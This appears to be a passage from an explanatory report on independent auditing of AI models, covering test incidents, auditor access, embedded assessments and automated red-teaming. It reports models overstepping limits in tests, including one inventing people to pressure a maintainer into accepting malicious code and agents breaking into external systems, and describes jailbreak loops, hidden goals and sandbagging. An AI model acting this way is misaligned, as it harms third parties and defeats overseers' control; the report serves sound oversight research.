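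AISI's tests went wrong for a different reason. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools, but did not tell them what they must not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the model to believe that it had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it invented several people and used them to press a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

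These incidents show a risk of adding evaluators that the usual calculations leave out. More evaluators make it more likely that at least one will find a flaw, but also that at least one will make a mistake that causes an accident. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of the others, ten evaluators have about a 40% chance of at least one. Using a single evaluator avoids some of that risk, but a fault in its test environment can then affect every developer that uses it.

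The fault at Irregular was not found early, even though the company had four large clients. Anthropic's first incidents happened in April, but it found them only in July. Google's happened in May, and The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google also detected them in July. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says either company could have caught the problem by checking internet access beforehand or reviewing the logs more thoroughly. As in a joint audit, each may have relied too much on the other. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own safeguards, although Irregular had run the test.

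The incidents were also rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts from those runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A random 20% check, like the one in Gujarat, would have had a 74% chance but would have required reading about 28,000 transcripts.

Having several developers helped once somebody looked. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic reported its findings to Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of its incident on 29 July. If each developer had kept its discovery private, the others might have kept using the same faulty environment.

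Evaluators have since concentrated on containing the models. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its internet controls, added monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. Irregular says it will check fictional names before every run and agree the details of each test more clearly with its customers. It is too early to know whether these changes will prevent another accident.

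*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, advises testers to limit models' permissions, practise emergency shutdowns and avoid relying on prompts alone. Anthropic and OpenAI had both relied partly on prompts that told their models they had no internet access. This made the models more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that customers should also be able to find out which of their past tests used a faulty setup. This would help a developer decide which results to discard and whom to warn.

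Anthropic and AISI have both approached METR about an independent review of their incidents. METR may notice causes that the people who ran the tests overlooked, and it could compare the two cases. But if it misses something in one review, it may well miss it in the other.

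## How much can outsiders find without inside access and time?

How much METR could learn from those two reviews would depend on what Anthropic and AISI let it see. Someone who could only question the models might never reproduce the accidents, but someone with the test logs, the network settings and a chance to interview the engineers could trace how each one happened. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

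- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs to the system and see its outputs, as an ordinary user can.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training sets), and can train it further.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor learns how the developer built and uses the system, from source code, training data, documents or the results of internal tests.

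When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received unpublished evidence through internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Interviews can be as useful as documents, because staff may know about problems that nobody has written down.

### What questions alone can miss

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers.

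Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains one eight-digit number. The 464 people in the prompt-injection competition held 271,588 chats. Even if they had tried a different number in each chat, they would have had about a 0.3% chance of finding the right one, and ten times as many people about a 3% chance. One person who could search the training data might find the number in an afternoon, if the model had learned it there.

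Auditors who see only outputs also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if the company later offers the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself is unlikely to help, since language models' explanations of how they reached a decision are often inaccurate.

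A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for harmful inputs automatically, which is more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is still there. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. An auditor who only asked questions might have mistaken the model's refusals for a lack of ability.

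Developers worry that deeper access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through a controlled connection that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room under legal obligations like those in other industries.

Most of this evidence concerns individual techniques, so it shows what auditors could do with more access but not how many more failures a typical team would find. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that benefits when developers give outsiders more access. Black-box access is also enough for some purposes, such as testing whether a stranger can trick a chatbot through its public website.

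An auditing game, in which teams search a model for a planted flaw, can measure the effect of access more directly, but only roughly if there are few teams. Suppose two teams receive the model's weights and training data, two others can only question it, and only the first two find the flaw. If access made no difference and each team had a 50% chance of success, this would still happen one time in 16. Such a game also couldn't compare the effect of access with that of team size. For that, the organisers would need several small teams and several large ones at each level of access.

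Some systems are impossible to test without inside access. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the AI agents working inside their companies, and members of the public can't reach those monitoring systems, however many volunteer. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Later in 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found weaknesses. Nobody gave a larger team the same task, so it isn't clear how many weaknesses these testers missed, but one or two people were evidently enough to find some that the companies had not.

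### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid what they were doing. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away after the attack.

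The investigators were originally due to make only one visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the set probably left out many agents that had only exchanged messages. When METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would probably have published that mistake.

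The broader set also let the investigators estimate how much they were missing. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they believed they had a little over 90% of the activity. Few auditors can estimate their coverage this well, and these investigators could do so only because OpenAI gave them the full message board as well as the transcripts.

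There was far too much material for three people to read. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). Suppose the average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. Reading all 1,300 transcripts at 250 words a minute would take about 130,000 hours. Three people working full time would need over 20 years, and even 100 people would need about eight months.

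The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and sometimes wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also been based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

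METR received free access but no other compensation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR says it noted in the published report any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its main conclusions. Readers can't check how much the wording changed, but METR could easily have left this admission out, so its inclusion is some reason to trust the rest.

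Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study." That is fair, although METR described its own answers as preliminary. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating the behaviour, including whether particular training runs caused it, could take weeks or months.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR much wider access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would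 with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. METR doesn't normally accept payment for its assessments, and it had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, so it can afford to refuse.

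Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is at the highest so far. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

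### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI arranged external tests of GPT-5's abilities in areas such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. In November 2026 it went further, naming in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* four organisations that will examine how it trains and monitors its models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, saved copies from different stages of training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
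| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably its monitoring system | Samples of saved copies of the model, and records of its training, testing and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, in order to correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, analysed with Goodfire's own tools |

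The time they have also varies. Apollo has four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Apollo has published its terms with OpenAI in some detail. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes similar terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may explain how this affects what readers can judge for themselves.

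Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may well be useful to OpenAI, but helping a company correct its model is different from checking the company's claims about it.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the company hasn't kept that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack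 messages.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This is a serious weakness, because an employee who thinks the company skipped an important test may not be on the list, and may keep quiet if speaking to an assessor means management will find out. Most of the named whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' fraud study said they had suffered for speaking up.

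Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the relevant records are outside Apollo's scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it would be less of a problem if Apollo could ask for any record it needed to check an employee's claim.

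Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. METR had proposed a broader alignment assessment in October, ideally with the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment it had agreed to was "less expansive". METR can still set its own priorities within the training run and access they agreed on.

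Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Shortly after OpenAI fired him, he said the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He knows the work well, but he may have a grievance.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September. Mowshowitz considers that plausible and is glad OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he agrees that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

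Six people may be too few to make full use of the access METR has at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some unread. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

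Krell's objection suggests that the number of auditors matters more when they have deep access. Extra people questioning the same chatbot soon add little. But if each person can read 2% of a company's safety records in the time available, six people who divide the work can read 12% and twelve can read 24%. The second six may still add fewer findings than the first if the first six started with the most important records.

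### Four checks or one?

OpenAI has divided the work among four assessors with mostly separate tasks, so one is unlikely to catch what another misses. If Transluce overlooks a flaw in the alignment tests, for example, Goodfire probably won't notice it.

Dividing the work doesn't necessarily reduce the number of failures found. Suppose there are four areas with equally many failures, and an assessor who spends all its time on one area finds 60% of the failures there. With one assessor per area, they find 60% overall. If each assessor instead spends a quarter of its time on every area, and finds about 20.5% of the failures in each, then together they find

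1 − (1 − 0.205)^4 ≈ 0.60

which is the same share. This assumes that they are equally good at everything and search independently. If each is much better in its own area, dividing the work is more effective.

Dividing the areas among assessors is a drawback when one of them does poor work or leaves. The share found then falls to 45%, and nobody finds anything in the abandoned area. If every assessor has covered all four areas, the share falls only to about 50%, spread evenly across them. Sharing areas also makes back-checks and capture-recapture estimates possible.

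The work of Apollo and METR will partly overlap, since both will look for misaligned behaviour that arises during training and for weaknesses in how OpenAI detects it. But they may examine different models, and could then reach different conclusions and both be right.

OpenAI also decides what all four evaluators can see. If it leaves a model or a team out of every agreement, all four will miss any problems there, however skilled or different they are. Under Anthropic's arrangement, METR can look much more widely, but no other evaluator yet has the access needed to notice what METR overlooks.

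Either company could improve its arrangement without hiring many more people. OpenAI could give Apollo and METR the records of the same training run, have them search the records separately for a few weeks, and then let them compare findings. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same access as METR for one part of its next risk report. Either company would then learn whether the second team had found anything the first had missed.

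## Can AI systems supply the number and variety of challengers?

A second team can be made up of AI models. One model looks for failures in the target model by writing a message meant to make it misbehave, reading the reply and revising the message. Another model, the judge, scores each reply. The process repeats until a reply scores high enough or the attempts run out.

Suppose the attacker wants a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. It asks directly, the chatbot refuses, and the judge gives the reply 1 out of 10. The attacker then asks for a scene in which a locksmith teaches an apprentice. The answer is vague and scores 4, so the attacker asks for the locksmith's exact words. Such revisions can matter a lot. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had no success with their attacker's first drafts and had to add a similar revision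 loop.

An evaluator can run a thousand copies of an AI attacker for much less than hiring a thousand people would cost. But the copies have the same training, so they may all try the same things.

### Pooling many copies

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that investigates a model by questioning it, searching its training data and examining its internal calculations. Anthropic tested the agent on an auditing game in which the model had a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early theories. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an AI system combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

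This is a large improvement, but perhaps less than one would expect from many agents. If attempts succeeded independently and a referee always recognised the right answer, four attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4) and ten would succeed 75%. Either the copies often made the same mistakes, or the system that combined their findings sometimes discarded the right answer. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

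In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. Their auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools. An attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

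One extra tool made the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. It didn't help at first, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs. But when another model wrote a varied set of openings for the target to continue, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Variety may be the reason, although the agent also saw the results of more openings than it would have tried itself. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

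The best later result comes from a different method. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and used those models to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59% of its attempts at the AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The real advantage may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool.

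These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 42%, which comes from a different task. When Shenoy and colleagues tried the add-on on a replica of Anthropic's hidden-goal model, it revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours but never the goal behind them. The add-on also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders who can only chat with a model can't use it.

### The cost of one more flaw

Running extra copies of the same AI system soon becomes an inefficient way to find new failures. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this problem in fuzzing, which means sending a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, they found that if the search method and the time available stay the same, each new flaw takes exponentially more machines to find.

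*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes two other results that help explain this. In one seven-day experiment, the amount of code a fuzzer reached tended to grow logarithmically, and in another study, the number of bugs rose in proportion to the code reached. Suppose a fuzzer finds its first bug after one machine-hour and one more each time its total running time doubles. It would find the fifth bug after 16 machine-hours, the tenth after 512 and the eleventh after 1,024.

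Extra machines can still save time. Sixteen machines could find the first five bugs in about an hour, which is useful just before a launch. But once the fuzzer has found ten bugs, another 512 machine-hours would find only one more. The developer would find ten more by using those hours on a second method that is equally good but finds different bugs.

An auditing agent can learn from a model's replies, so its costs may not rise as steeply as a fuzzer's. But the reasoning about fuzzers still applies if every copy of the agent starts with the same ideas and gives up at the same obstacles.

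### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies can make surprisingly similar mistakes, so using several of them may vary the search less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly, using one set of results from 349 models and another from 71. The models often chose the same wrong answer. Two of them, from the companies Google and Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

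Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. A developer that builds its automated red team from the most capable models may therefore get less variety than it would expect from the number of companies that made them.

The effect on an audit depends on how the developer combines the results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

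An audit doesn't need a majority if one challenger can demonstrate a failure. A computer can rerun an attack to check that it works, so the developer can accept the finding even if 14 other models missed it. It is much harder to tell which of 15 theories about a model's hidden goal is correct. Every available model may also fail on some questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly.

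In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models searched for flaws in a set of tests for AI agents, which is closer to an audit than answering exam questions is. The tests had 24 known defects. The best model found 13 of them and all five together found 20, at a cost of under $15. Each model found something the others missed. However, five searches have an advantage over one even when the same model does them all, so it would be useful to know how many defects five runs of the best model would have found.

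The experiment also shows why checking reports could become most of the work. One model reported 114 possible defects but found only 11 of the 24 known ones. Some of its other reports may have described real, unlisted defects, but someone would have to check them. With added summaries of what AI agents had done on the tests, the same model found 16 known defects, while the combined total for all five models rose only from 20 to 21. The extra information therefore helped a single challenger much more than it helped the varied team.

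*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates the value of variety theoretically. In its calculations, extra auditors stop helping after the first three or four. At that point, the auditors miss 9.0% of faults if they share an underlying model with the system they check, compared with 4.6% if the models come from different vendors. These figures depend on assumed error rates, so they only illustrate the argument for variety.

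### Changing the method

Agents that use the same model can also find different failures if they search differently. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their agents transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that had already tested each target in a range of scenarios. These agents succeeded slightly less often overall than agents with only a chat interface (30.9% versus 35.5%), but they were much better at finding one of the planted behaviours.

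| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If runs were independent, two chat-only agents would detect these behaviours 73% of the time on average, and one agent of each kind would detect them 85% of the time. Two agents with transcripts would do about as well as the mixed pair. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours because the results differed so much, so the benefit would probably be smaller for the other 12.

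Having the transcripts also made agents explore less. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only agents, and half of them used their questions to test theories taken from the summaries. This is a reason for automated challengers, like human auditors, to search separately before they share results.

Developers can get some variety by testing each other's models. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models.

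### Attackers that learn one trick

Training an attacking model can make its attacks succeed more often, but it may also make them more alike. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model three times, rewarding it only when an attack worked. A defending model trained alongside it, learning to refuse the successful attacks. After training, the attacker's first attempt against the original defender worked on 58% to 85% of 26 test goals, up from at most 4% before training.

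Tava measured variety by using software to turn each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating the average distance between attacks with the same goal. This distance fell by 37% to 39%. The attacks had also become longer, which affects the measure, but the distance still fell by 28% to 32% among attacks of similar length. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from about 14% early in training to 63% by the end.

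Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the red team was steadily improving. Tava had no comparison attacker trained with a different reward, and decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which could exaggerate the loss of variety. In two of the three runs, variety rose before it fell. The experiment used fairly small models and single-message attacks, so longer conversations might give different results.

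One remedy is to reward variety directly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a system in which one model generates goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and a second model learns to achieve them. The second model is rewarded both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts. Other researchers use quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack of each kind instead of only the best overall.

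The main drawback of variety is that unfamiliar attacks often fail, so a varied attacker may have a lower success rate even if it reveals more weaknesses. If the reward for novelty is too large, the attacker may produce strange messages that never work. OpenAI notes that automated red teamers have often either had this problem or repeated known strategies.

The reward also has to measure a useful kind of difference between attacks. If it measures differences in wording, an attacker could earn it by rephrasing one trick. Rewarding attacks that cover different categories avoids that, but somebody must first decide what the categories are, and the attacker then earns nothing extra for looking outside them.

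### How much do instructions matter?

Varying the instructions may be an easier way to get variety than using different models. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that they gave challengers very different instructions, some a single sentence long and others more than 500 words.

They then took five real sets of instructions, written for human red teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

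| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The best level of detail in the instructions depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. One physical-harm instruction named the poison ricin, which a well-guarded model is likely to refuse to discuss.

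Feffer and colleagues chose the harm and the level of detail themselves, so the evidence about those two properties is experimental. The other properties mostly came with the original instructions. There were only five originals, so the ones that included examples could have done better for some other reason.

The study also used simulated challengers, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. It measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how many of a model's weaknesses they covered. Agents given examples succeeded about 50% more often, perhaps because they had a pattern to copy. If so, a developer that gave every agent the same examples could get more successful attacks but find fewer weaknesses. It could avoid this by giving some agents examples and others only a broad goal, though the study didn't test such a mixture.

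### People and automated testers

Few studies have given people and AI agents the same auditing task. In one auditing game, three of four human teams found the hidden goal, while a single Anthropic agent succeeded 13% of the time and pooled agents 42%. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, and the people and agents worked under different conditions. Anthropic also reports that its agents sometimes lost track of what they had done during a long investigation, a problem it wouldn't expect a person to have.

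Automated tools may do better on other tasks. In a different auditing game, human teams couldn't reliably identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests. Shenoy and colleagues found that their add-on reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from those models, compared with 15.8% from similar models that weren't deliberately doing badly. That difference is enough to justify a closer look at a model, but a developer who treated every report as proof would get many false alarms.

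AI agents are more practical than people for research on this question because they can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer. Researchers could use AuditBench to compare ten copies of one agent with two copies each of five different agents, giving every agent the same time and access. This would separate the effect of variety from that of number, at least for AI challengers, and would cost far less than hiring hundreds of human auditors.

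For now, people and agents often work together. In January 2026, Anthropic described a blind test in which a person used an automated auditing agent to examine several models. The person identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Anthropic hadn't trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so the test was easier than finding a model that conceals its aims.

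The human part of this work may be hard to expand. Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. But it produced many suspicious transcripts, which Anthropic says a person had to review. Other agents can do some of this checking. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents that reviewed another agent's fact-checks were more accurate than that agent was alone, even when the reviewer was the weaker agent. But reviewing helped mainly by combining evidence the agents had already found.

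OpenAI expects that people will need more knowledge to judge the risks of models as they become more capable. If a thousand agents each produce a plausible protocol for making a virus more dangerous, a developer may still have only a few virologists who can tell which would work.
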